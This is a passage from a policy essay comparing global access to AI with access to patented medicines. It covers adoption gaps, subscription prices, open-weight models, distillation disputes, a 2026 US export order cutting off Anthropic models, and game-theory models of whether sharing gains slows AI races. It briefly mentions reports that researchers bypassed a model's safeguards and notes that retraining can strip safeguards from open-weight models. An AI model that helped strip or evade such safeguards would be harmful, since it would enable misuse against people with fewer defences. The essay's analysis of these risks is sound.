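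The United States is making that harder. It left the WHO in January 2026 and has been using its health aid agreements with African governments to seek direct access to pathogen samples. A government that depends on American money for its HIV programme may struggle to refuse. If the United States gets samples that way, American companies will have less need to sign a contract with the WHO.

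## Data on access to AI: how far AI resembles a patented medicine

Poorer countries have less to bargain with over AI than over vaccines, because vaccine makers need virus samples from them, while a developer in California can train an AI model without any help from Malawi. But AI has spread much faster than HIV treatment did, and in most countries anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a chatbot for free. So poor countries may not have to fight for AI as they had to fight for drugs.

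### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates that 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 28.8 per cent in the Global North and 16.2 per cent in the Global South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report. For the previous quarter, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gave 27.5 and 15.4 per cent. The gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, although use grew slightly faster in the South in proportional terms, by 5.2 per cent against 4.7 per cent. Microsoft extrapolates from data on its own software, so the estimates are least certain where few people own a computer.

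Income makes a much bigger difference in the World Bank's figures. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that in May 2025 internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries, eight times as often as those in lower-middle-income countries and three times as often as those in upper-middle-income countries. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, compared with more than nine in ten in high-income countries, so visits per person in the whole population were well over a hundred times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones.

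Microsoft finds a much smaller gap partly because it counts people rather than visits, so someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who works with AI all day. Microsoft's Global South category also includes many middle-income countries. The World Bank's comparison covers only ChatGPT and is 18 months old, but it probably gives a better idea of how little the poorest countries use AI.

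The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, for political and security reasons. Drug companies, by contrast, have usually excluded countries from their licences because they expected to make money there. Gilead left Brazil and Colombia out of its licences for lenacapavir, but people in both countries can buy ChatGPT, as people almost everywhere can.

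### Subscriptions and local incomes

A UN commission on broadband has proposed that basic internet access should cost no more than 2 per cent of average income. A blog post, *Artificial Intelligence for the few*, applied this test to ChatGPT and found that the $20 Plus plan passed in only a handful of wealthy countries and the $200 Pro plan in none.

OpenAI already sold a cheaper plan than Plus, ChatGPT Go, in many countries, though the post treated Plus as the cheapest. Go cost ₦7,000 ($4.71) a month in Nigeria in October 2025, according to TechCabal's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT’s cheapest plan to Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa* (2025). OpenAI introduced Go in India in August 2025 and took it to 170 more countries before launching it everywhere ChatGPT operates, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). The table applies the 2 per cent test to each price.

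| Plan | Price per month | Price per year | Average income at which it costs 2% | Share of a $1,000 yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, Nigeria | $4.71 | $57 | $2,826 | 6% |
| Go, United States | $8 | $96 | $4,800 | 10% |
| Plus | $20 | $240 | $12,000 | 24% |
| Pro | $200 | $2,400 | $120,000 | 240% |

Go makes a paid plan affordable in many middle-income countries, though it still fails the test in the poorest ones. OpenAI has a commercial reason to sell it. Muppidi reported in The Information that the company expected the number of Go subscribers to grow about 36-fold in 2026, to 112 million, and hoped to earn more by showing them advertisements than by relying on the $20 plan. Advertisers generally pay less to reach poor people, so this business model may support a modest discount in Nigeria but gives OpenAI little reason to offer its most expensive services there.

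### Connections, skills and languages

For the poorest people, getting online is often a bigger problem than paying for a chatbot. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home. In low-income countries, a mobile package with five gigabytes of data costs more than 15 per cent of the average person's budget, according to Mahler and colleagues. Food takes about 60 per cent, so the package would take more than a third of the rest. In 2023, fewer than 5 per cent of people in these countries had basic digital skills such as sending email or searching the web.

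Someone without a smartphone could in principle use AI by text message, but mobile operators charge businesses so much for automated texts that few could afford to offer such a service. The Center for Global Development, a research group in Washington, estimates that the typical markup may be as high as 9,000 per cent. At that markup, the price of one text would cover the cost of delivering more than 90. Governments could lower the price by regulating their own mobile operators, without any action by OpenAI.

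Language is another obstacle. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but only a little over 1,000 have the social, digital and data foundations that developers need to include them meaningfully in AI systems, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026). The panel, which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, also found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. A chatbot may therefore be less useful and less safe in such a language than in English.

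### Do countries need frontier models?

In November 2026 the same panel published a brief on how countries can build AI capacity. It concluded that countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own, and that frontier models are not the only route. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) quotes the panel's view that economy-wide gains from frontier models "remain uncertain". The panel recommended narrower tools and investment in local data, which developers can reuse across models but which attracts the least money. The panel said a country can adapt a language model at modest cost with open models, rented computers and carefully selected data.

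The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* adds that tools for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. In India, health workers have used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved thousands of patients from preventable blindness because a network of clinics was ready to treat them, and HIV drugs likewise depended on health services.

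The brief's order of priorities is sensible for poor countries, since a government with unreliable electricity gains little from the world's best model. A country may reasonably start with narrow tools, but it may still lose a great deal if it cannot get frontier models later. Frontier models can now do software work that takes a skilled person a day or more, and narrow tools cannot replace them for that. A bank in Nairobi also has to defend its network against attackers who may be using much better AI than it has.

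### Where the comparison with medicines holds

AI, like a patented medicine, costs a lot to develop and is controlled by a few companies. How far the resemblance goes beyond that depends on whether a company keeps its model on its own servers or publishes the weights (the trained parameters).

| | Patented pill | Hosted frontier model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of serving one more person | About 12 cents for a day's standard HIV treatment | Computing power for every use | The same, but the user or a hosting company pays |
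| What stops others supplying it | The patent | Secret weights and control of the servers | Little, apart from the cost of chips |
| Can the owner take it back? | Not once patients have the pills | Yes, at once | No |
| Harm to others from misuse | Rare | Possibly severe; the company can watch for it and block users | Possibly severe; the developer cannot block anyone |

#### Computing power can run short

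An AI model, unlike a pill, needs new calculations for each user, and the supply of chips is limited. Suppose a company's computers can handle a million long tasks a day, and each task costs $1 to run. Customers in rich countries pay $10 per task, and customers in poor countries can pay $2. If the rich customers want only 800,000 tasks, the company earns an extra $200,000 a day by selling the other 200,000 at $2. But if they want the full million, each task sold for $2 displaces one that would have sold for $10, so the company earns $8 less.

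AI therefore resembles HIV pills when companies have spare computing capacity, and COVID-19 vaccines in early 2021 when chips are scarce. With spare capacity, a discount for the poor can even be profitable. Agents that work for hours use far more computing power than short chats, so a company could keep offering a free chatbot everywhere while reserving its most valuable services for those who pay most.

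Any given level of AI ability may be scarce only temporarily. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Standard HIV treatment took ten years to become about 155 times cheaper. But a patient taking older HIV drugs in 2010 still got most of the benefit of newer ones, while a programmer using a 2022 model today would be at a severe disadvantage.

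#### Secret weights and foreign servers

Removing patents would not enable a government to copy Claude or GPT-6. Companies do patent AI methods, but they keep the weights secret and store them on their own or rented servers. A health ministry in Africa cannot enforce an order to hand over weights stored in Virginia. In 2025, three-quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China, according to the UN scientific panel.

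In one way, a model would be easier to copy than an mRNA vaccine. Afrigen had Moderna's formula but had to work out the manufacturing process. An engineer who has a model's weights and enough chips can run the model within days, without knowing how it was trained. The engineer would need that knowledge only to build the next model. The barrier around a frontier model is harder to cross than a patent, but the company can never restore it once the weights are out.

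### Open-weight models as generics

Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and they trail the best closed models by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a longer delay for cybersecurity. By comparison, even generic lenacapavir came 16 months after the original.

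Open-weight models also push prices down. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output from its R1 model. OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1, a model of roughly similar ability. Because DeepSeek had published R1's weights, other companies could host the model and compete for customers, just as Indian manufacturers competed to sell the same HIV drugs.

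Users have taken up these models quickly. A 2025 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that models from Chinese developers made up about 17 per cent of the previous year's downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, slightly more than American models. Microsoft estimated at the start of 2026 that DeepSeek's use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one person may download a model many times without ever running it, and a single copy on a server can serve millions of people.

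Even when a model's file is free, running it costs money. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, which fill 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A leading AI chip of the time held 80 gigabytes and cost roughly $30,000, so one copy needed at least 13 chips, costing about $390,000. Few clinics could pay for that, though many could rent time on someone else's copy or use a smaller model. Similarly, the Medicines Patent Pool's licences did much more to give generic companies permission to sell drugs than to bring drugs onto the market.

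Open AI models also differ from generics in who makes them. Cipla copied other companies' drugs, whereas Moonshot and DeepSeek train their own models and choose to give them away, so they are more like rival originators that have waived their patents. They can stop releasing models whenever they like. Alibaba, another leading Chinese developer, published many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed. If a developer stopped, users could keep the models they already had, but these would soon fall behind.

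#### The dispute over copying answers

American companies say that some Chinese developers copy their models through distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than producing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in early 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

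The dispute over distillation resembles the one over exclusive rights to clinical trial data. In both, the originator can reasonably complain that copiers don't share its costs, and stopping them would probably make cheap copies scarcer. But AI companies have a weaker legal position. Governments grant data exclusivity by law, while a ban on distillation usually rests on a company's terms of service, which are hard to enforce against someone using a false name in another country.

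Critics also point out that American developers trained their models on other people's writing, mostly without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This history weakens the moral case for treating a model's answers as private property, though it does not excuse fraudulent accounts. The practical danger for poor countries is that companies will respond to distillation by restricting access across whole regions, which would hurt ordinary users as well as copiers.

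### Access that someone can switch off

People outside the United States who depend on hosted AI can lose access to it when the US government orders it, as happened in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every foreign national. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the order applied "whether inside or outside the United States", so it included some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it shut off both models for all its customers.

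The European Union negotiated for weeks to gain access to Mythos, then lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected American organisations. It lifted the restrictions four days later, and Fable 5 returned to general sale on 1 July, after customers had gone almost three weeks without it.

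Accounts of the reason differ. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* attributes the order to concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Either would be a serious worry, but a hospital in Denmark that relied on Fable had no say in the order.

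The legal basis was also new. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely did not count as exporting it. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked this power. An American customer with employees in Canada sued. If the department's interpretation stands, an American official can send a letter to cut off a foreign user of any hosted American model.

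India's halt on vaccine exports in 2021 cut off new supplies, but people who had already received a dose stayed protected. When a hosted model goes offline, all its users lose access to it at once. A country that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids this risk and can keep sensitive data at home. OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* counts this kind of sovereignty among the benefits of openness. But the chips in those computers probably came from one American designer, so the country would still depend on foreign suppliers for new ones.

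### When access is dangerous

If a patient in Zambia gets a cheap HIV pill, nobody else is worse off. Antibiotics are a partial exception, because careless use breeds resistant bacteria. Frontier AI, unlike nearly all medicines, gives its users power to attack other people. Anthropic first released Mythos in April 2026 only to selected companies and agencies, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers with similar tools found them.

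Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November under a more settled arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Most people therefore get nearly all the model's abilities, and Anthropic decides who gets the rest.

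That is a sensible way to handle a dangerous product, but it creates a new kind of exclusion. A power company in Ghana needs to find flaws in its network as much as one in Ohio does, but it has fewer engineers to do it. It may also have more trouble proving to an American company that it is trustworthy. At their June summit in France, the G7 countries discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models. Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase fears of a security gap between the countries inside it and the rest.

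As the summit ended, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join the AI cooperation organisation that Beijing is setting up. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts China's cheap or free models with the G7's talk of restricted access. But open weights carry the risk that the restrictions are meant to prevent, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and its developer can neither see nor stop this. The UN scientific panel considers developers' control over closed models much greater but "currently insufficient". It also warns that countries in the Global South are especially vulnerable to misuse because they have fewer means of defence, so they have more to lose from careless sharing as well as from exclusion.

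Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company restricts a model for safety or to protect its business. Drug companies used to cast doubt on the quality of generics, and the WHO responded by testing them itself. AI has no equivalent authority that both companies and poor countries accept. Developers mostly set their own thresholds for holding a model back, and nobody outside routinely checks them.

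### AI versions of the medicine mechanisms

#### Compulsory access

Under an AI version of the compulsory licence, a government would have to order a company to hand over its model weights or serve customers it would rather refuse. Only a government with power over the company could enforce that order. The US government showed in June 2026 that it can decide who uses an American model, and it could in theory require companies to serve poor countries, as many governments require telephone companies to serve remote villages. But it has used that power to keep foreigners out, and the foreign patients and programmers who would benefit from such a requirement do not vote in American elections.

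A large market such as India or the European Union could make fair access a condition of doing business there. A small country that tried this would risk losing the service, as Thailand lost Abbott's new medicines. An order to hand over the weights of a model like Mythos would permanently spread its dangerous abilities. Compulsion is more promising where governments provide publicly funded support, because they can attach access conditions to grants, public data or cheap computing power before a company accepts them. The United States failed to do this when it funded Moderna's vaccine.

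#### A licence pool

Open-weight developers already offer everyone the same standard licence, usually for free, so an equivalent of the Medicines Patent Pool would add little for them. Developers of closed frontier models would give away their main asset by joining one, and no government is threatening them with anything worse if they refuse.

Narrow models for health are better candidates. Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines* describes guidance on intellectual property in health AI that the WHO, the International Telecommunication Union and the World Intellectual Property Organization published in July 2026. The agencies recommend "field-of-use" licences, which limit where or for what purpose someone may use a product. A company that makes software for reading chest X-rays could keep exclusive sales in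 Europe and license the software to a Kenyan manufacturer for use in East Africa. This closely resembles a voluntary licence for an HIV drug. Such a licence can work because the model is small enough to run on local equipment and a criminal could do little with it. But the guidance is not binding, and a licensor could again leave out the more profitable middle-income countries.

The AI Commons for Global Health pools the things that developers need besides a model. The Clinton Health Access Initiative, which negotiated lower prices for generic HIV drugs in the 2000s, launched it in July 2026 with the Agency Fund and Endless Network. According to the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *AI Commons for Global Health* (2026), the project's working groups plan a marketplace for health data from poorer countries, a free design for software that helps clinicians make decisions, tests of whether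 a tool works in a particular setting, and advice for governments on what to buy. A developer in Mozambique who can already download a good model may need these more than another licence. The project has no results yet.

UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, has proposed a hub, modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network, that would help developing countries obtain AI technology and expertise. It could offer training, which a pool of licences lacks. Like the COVID-19 technology pool, though, it could share only what companies chose to contribute.

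#### Tiered pricing

Of the ways to widen access to medicines, tiered pricing applies best to AI, because AI companies already practise it. ChatGPT Go costs about 40 per cent less in Nigeria than in the United States. In poor countries, HIV drugs can cost less than a hundredth of the American price, a much larger discount.

If companies gave discounts to institutions instead of individuals, few customers elsewhere could get them by disguising their location. A company can check that a hospital is in Malawi, and the hospital has little reason to resell its access. The UN agencies' guidance similarly suggests that health systems in poor countries pay reduced fees for cloud services. The discounts would still be at risk whenever chips were scarce, and a company could end them at any time.

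#### A purchase fund

The UN Secretary-General's proposed $3 billion fund could buy computing power or subscriptions for poor countries, much as the Global Fund buys medicines. At the Nigerian price, it would pay for a year of ChatGPT Go for 53 million people, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries. Many of the others lack the electricity or internet connection needed to use it, so the fund would probably achieve more by helping to pay for electricity and internet access.

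How much competition the fund creates also depends on what it buys. Donors were able to bring down HIV drug prices because several manufacturers could make the same pill. At most a few companies can sell access to any one closed model, but dozens can host the same open-weight model and bid against each other for a large contract. A fund that bought computing time for open-weight models would therefore have more bargaining power.

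Critics fear the fund would mainly enrich the companies that already dominate AI. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. This objection is weaker if the aim is better health care rather than independence, because the Global Fund also bought from profitable companies and patients still got the drugs.

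#### An advance market commitment

Donors could promise to buy an AI tool that nobody would otherwise develop. One possible product is software that detects tuberculosis from the sound of a cough. The Global Fund and Google's charitable arm are working on such a tool, which is still in trials. Health services miss about 3.6 to 4 million people with the disease each year.

Suppose a company needs $15 million to collect recordings and test the software in several countries. Health ministries want five million screenings a year and will pay 50 cents for each, and each costs the company 30 cents to provide. The company would earn $1 million a year and need 15 years to recover its money, so it does not start. If donors promise an extra $2 for each of the first ten million screenings, the company earns $22 million in two years. In return, it agrees to keep charging no more than 50 cents for the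 next ten years. The donors spend the $20 million only if the software works.

This mechanism transfers well to small, well-defined tools. Donors can write an accuracy test in advance, though they need to keep the test data secret, because a model trained on that data can score well and still fail with patients. The mechanism works poorly for frontier models, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to build them and any specification donors wrote today would be out of date before anyone delivered the product.

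#### A public ranking

Since 2008 a Dutch foundation has published the Access to Medicine Index, which ranks 20 large drug companies every two years on what they do for patients in poorer countries. A similar index for AI could score developers on their local prices, how well their models perform in neglected languages, how much notice they give before withdrawing a service, and how fairly they treat organisations that apply for restricted models. It would need no treaty or court, and secrecy would be less of an obstacle because researchers can test most of these things as ordinary customers.

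Companies respond to rankings, but the improvement does not always last. AI developers averaged 37 points out of 100 on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The average fell to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had made the test harder.

A company can also score well while strongly resisting compulsory measures. Novartis, which came first in the 2024 medicines index, had fought Colombia over imatinib. GSK came second while its subsidiary ViiV was contesting Colombia's licence for dolutegravir. Companies are ranked on the access they choose to give, so rankings work best when something else limits how much a company can refuse.

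### Will markets spread AI anyway?

Many economists would question whether AI needs any of these mechanisms when prices are falling, basic chatbots are free and Chinese companies give away good models. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that since July 2023 the number of weekly users has grown by the largest percentage in countries with low human development. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. In 2000, drug companies could not point to a similar spread of their medicines in Africa.

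OpenAI gives growth rates rather than numbers of users. Use grows fiftyfold in a country that goes from 1,000 users to 50,000, but only tenfold in one that goes from ten million to 100 million, even though the second country adds 90 million people. Fast growth from almost nothing is expected early on, and we can't predict from it where growth will stop.

Still, much of the objection is right. Markets will probably bring a useful chatbot to most people who have a smartphone and can afford data, and donors would waste money by paying for what advertising already covers. Markets are much less likely to produce tools for people who speak a small language and have little money, or to guarantee a hospital that its software will still work next month. Cheap models also won't bring electricity to places that lack it. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* therefore urges governments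 to invest in foundations such as electricity and to favour affordable "small AI" that suits local needs.

Mobile phones are a more recent precedent than medicines. They spread across Africa after 2000 mainly because companies could make money selling prepaid calls, and no treaty on sharing their benefits was needed. But 25 years later, most people in low-income countries are still offline.

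## Models of AI races: whether sharing the gains would slow them

Markets may bring AI to most people with a smartphone, but they also reward whichever developer releases a better model first. A developer that fears losing may skip safety tests to save time, and its rivals may then skip theirs. Some supporters of benefit sharing think it could ease this pressure. If the winner had promised the losers a share of the gains, losing would be less bad, and developers would have less reason to take dangerous risks to win.

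Researchers study this argument with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two equally good developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or hasty. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. A hasty developer beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time. But a hasty winner has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

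If the loser gets no share, a developer does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, a hasty developer has a 64 per cent chance of winning without a disaster, so it expects 64, compared with 50 if it is careful too. If the rival is hasty, a developer expects 40 by being hasty too and 20 by being careful. Both are therefore hasty and expect 40 each, although each would expect 50 if both were careful.

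If the winner has to give the loser a fraction *s* of the prize, two careful developers still expect 50 each, because each is as likely to give up a share as to receive one. A developer that turns hasty against a careful rival keeps less when it wins and gets something when it loses, so it expects 64(1 − *s*) + 20*s*, or 64 − 44*s*. This falls below 50 when *s* is above about 32 per cent, so neither developer then gains by turning hasty alone, and mutual care is stable.

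Ending a race that is already reckless takes a larger share. If both developers are hasty, each expects 40. If one of them becomes careful, it expects 20(1 − *s*) + 64*s*, or 20 + 44*s*, which is more than 40 only when *s* is above about 45 per cent.

| What one developer expects | No share | 40% share | 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Hasty against a careful rival | 64 | 46.4 | 42 |
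| Careful against a hasty rival | 20 | 37.6 | 42 |
| Both hasty | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With a 40 per cent share, two developers who are both careful or both hasty will stay that way unless they change together. This is a reason to agree on the share while both are still careful.

The developers also have to believe the promise. If both think the winner will keep it only half the time, a promised share is worth half as much to them, and the first threshold doubles to about 64 per cent, which is more than an equal split. After Moderna narrowed its patent pledge and India halted vaccine exports during the pandemic, a developer could reasonably doubt a promise to share a much larger prize.

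The required share is sensitive to the other assumptions too.

| Change to the example | Share needed to keep two careful developers careful |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| A hasty developer beats a careful one 70% of the time, not 80% | 23% |
| A hasty winner causes a disaster 10% of the time, not 20% | 42% |
| A disaster also costs each developer a further 50 | 14% |
| Losing also costs the loser 50, for example because the winner can dominate it | 66% |
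| Both expect the winner to pay only half the time | 64% |

Companies that compete for profit may be near the top of this table. States that fear military domination are closer to the fifth row, where even half the prize would not be enough.

### Paying rivals and paying poor countries

In this game the winner shares with the other developer, but most promises to share AI's benefits concern people who are not in the race. Suppose the winner gave 40 per cent of the prize to poor countries and nothing to its rival. Two careful developers would each expect 30 per cent of the prize, and one that turned hasty would expect 38.4 per cent. Turning hasty would still raise a developer's expected winnings by 28 per cent, the same as when nobody shared anything, so the gift would not make the race safer, though it might do a great deal of good.

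Giving part of the prize to outsiders can slow the race if a disaster would destroy more than the prize. When each developer would lose a further 50 in a disaster, giving away 43 per cent of the prize makes it stable for both to be careful, because the smaller prize is no longer worth the risk. Giving 14 per cent to the rival would have the same effect.

This is a problem for using the windfall clause to slow a race between the United States and China. In the earlier example, a company earning $3 trillion gave away 12.4 per cent of its profits. If the distributor paid everyone in the world equally, people in China would receive about a sixth of that money, or 2 per cent of the American company's profits, which is far below any of the thresholds in the table.

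### What the published models add

Researchers have studied races like this since at least 2013. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013) describes teams that can each gain speed by giving up safety. Each team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. Safety runs from 0 to 1, and the winner's level is the chance that it avoids a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called "enmity". When enmity is at its maximum of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

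If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, *n* is the number of teams, and capability ranges from 0 to μ. When μ is 1, two teams with maximum enmity face a 50 per cent risk, and halving the enmity removes it. A promised share of the prize can halve the enmity. If the winner keeps two-thirds and the loser gets one-third, losing is half as good as winning, so *e* is 0.5.

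With more teams, the winner has to give away more of the prize, and sharing reduces the risk by less. Five teams with maximum enmity face an 80 per cent risk. To make losing half as good as winning for every loser, the winner would have to give away two-thirds of the prize, and the risk would still be 60 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. If two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, the risk in the same example rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that sees a close competitor cuts safety to stay ahead. Inspectors checking that each side is keeping an agreement could therefore increase the risk if they also revealed how close the race was.

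#### A model of three AI companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies as they move from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going more slowly gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each advance. One company wins a prize for commercial leadership, and companies that finish earlier are more likely to win it. Each company also has a business that it keeps whether or not it wins.

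In the main example, the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. The racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 per cent.

Gan measures the pressure to race by how much a month's delay must improve safety before a company will wait. With three companies, the delay must lower the accumulated hazard, a running total of the risk, by 0.75 + 15π percentage points, where π is the prize's share of the industry's value. When π is one-half, the required reduction is about 8.3 points. If π falls to one-quarter, the required reduction is 4.5 points, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent. The winner could bring this about by giving each of the other two companies a sixth of the prize, or one-third in total.

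If the winner gave that third to poor countries instead, π would be 0.4 and the figure would fall only to 6.75. This would slow the race somewhat, unlike in the two-developer game, because a catastrophe would also destroy the companies' existing businesses. But a dollar paid to a rival slows the race more than a dollar paid to anyone else.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model so that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on research. When Gan started from a 25 per cent risk instead, the contest for the prize accounted for less of the danger. The rest arises because each company ignores the harm its own speed could do to the others, and sharing the prize does not correct that.

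In this model, if one company alone slowed to the pace that is best for all three together, the other two would slow down only partly, and the risk would be 57 per cent. The company that slowed would bear most of the commercial cost and get about a quarter of the safety that a common rule would bring.

#### Does a worse disaster make rivals more careful?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rivals will not slow down by themselves, however bad the possible disaster. In Tan's model, two rivals decide when to deploy a powerful system that may be unsafe. If one holds back, the other deploys a system that is just as risky, and a disaster would hurt both equally. Neither can lower the risk by waiting, so the size of the disaster has no effect on who deploys or when.

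Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each side. With no sharing, the rivals deploy once the prize is worth 12.5. A developer without a competitor would wait until the prize was worth 37.5, when the expected gain would cover its own expected losses. If it also counted the other side's losses, it would wait until 62.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region", because competition makes developers deploy there even though they expect to lose by it.

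If the loser gets a share *S*, the rivals' threshold becomes 10 ÷ [0.8 × (1 − 2*S*)]. A 40 per cent share raises it to 62.5, the socially best level. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 for each side, the share has to be about 49 per cent. With an equal split, neither side has a reason to deploy first, since the other would get the same half without paying to deploy. Tan considers some excess delay a useful margin of safety, although it would also postpone the benefits.

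Sharing the gains does not slow the race when each developer believes its own system is safer. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. With the same costs as before, it would rather deploy first than let its rival do so, however small the prize and even if they split it equally. Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning. Independent tests that both sides trust might remove this motive.

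Tan therefore combines sharing with liability. A developer would put up a deposit and forfeit it for deploying a system without a safety certificate. In the example the deposit would have to be 200, twice what each side would lose in a disaster. Tan concedes that no company or state could post enough to cover global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some haste.

Other researchers are more optimistic about self-restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. The leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. According to Gan's summary, the firms may race forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead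 two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, the loser's payoff depends on the size of the winner's advantage, which a promised share would reduce.

The disagreement is largely about whether holding back lowers the risk. If one firm's pause leads its rival to pause too, both have a reason to stop, and that reason is stronger when the possible disaster is worse. If the rival will deploy regardless, only changing what the winner and loser receive can help. Sharing therefore matters most when rivals don't expect each other to hold back, but that is also when they are least likely to trust a promise to share.

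### Sharing technology with a rival

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technology. Later work shows how this can go wrong. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a new technology for military or political advantage. Each state learns more about the technology over time. At any point it can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build, which makes it more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster.

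A state that is far behind may not use the technology, because it would be risking a disaster for a small chance of winning. If someone helps it catch up, it has a real chance of winning and may start to take risks. In the model, this happens when the two states are only moderately hostile or the lagging state has little capability. But a very hostile state with a technology that works fairly well may already be taking risks, since it sees no other way to win. Helping that state catch up can make the race safer, because it can then get the same performance at lower risk.

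Stafford and colleagues did not model payments of money. They found that lower enmity never increased the risk, and a credible promise to pay the loser would work the same way, because it would make a rival's victory less harmful to the loser. Money is therefore the safer thing to share in this model, because it would not help a lagging state build anything, though in reality a government could spend it on chips.

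Even sharing safety research can backfire. In one example with fairly low enmity, neither state uses its most powerful version if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If researchers reduce that chance to 16 per cent, both states start using it at every stage, and the overall risk goes up. A much larger improvement would bring the overall risk down again.

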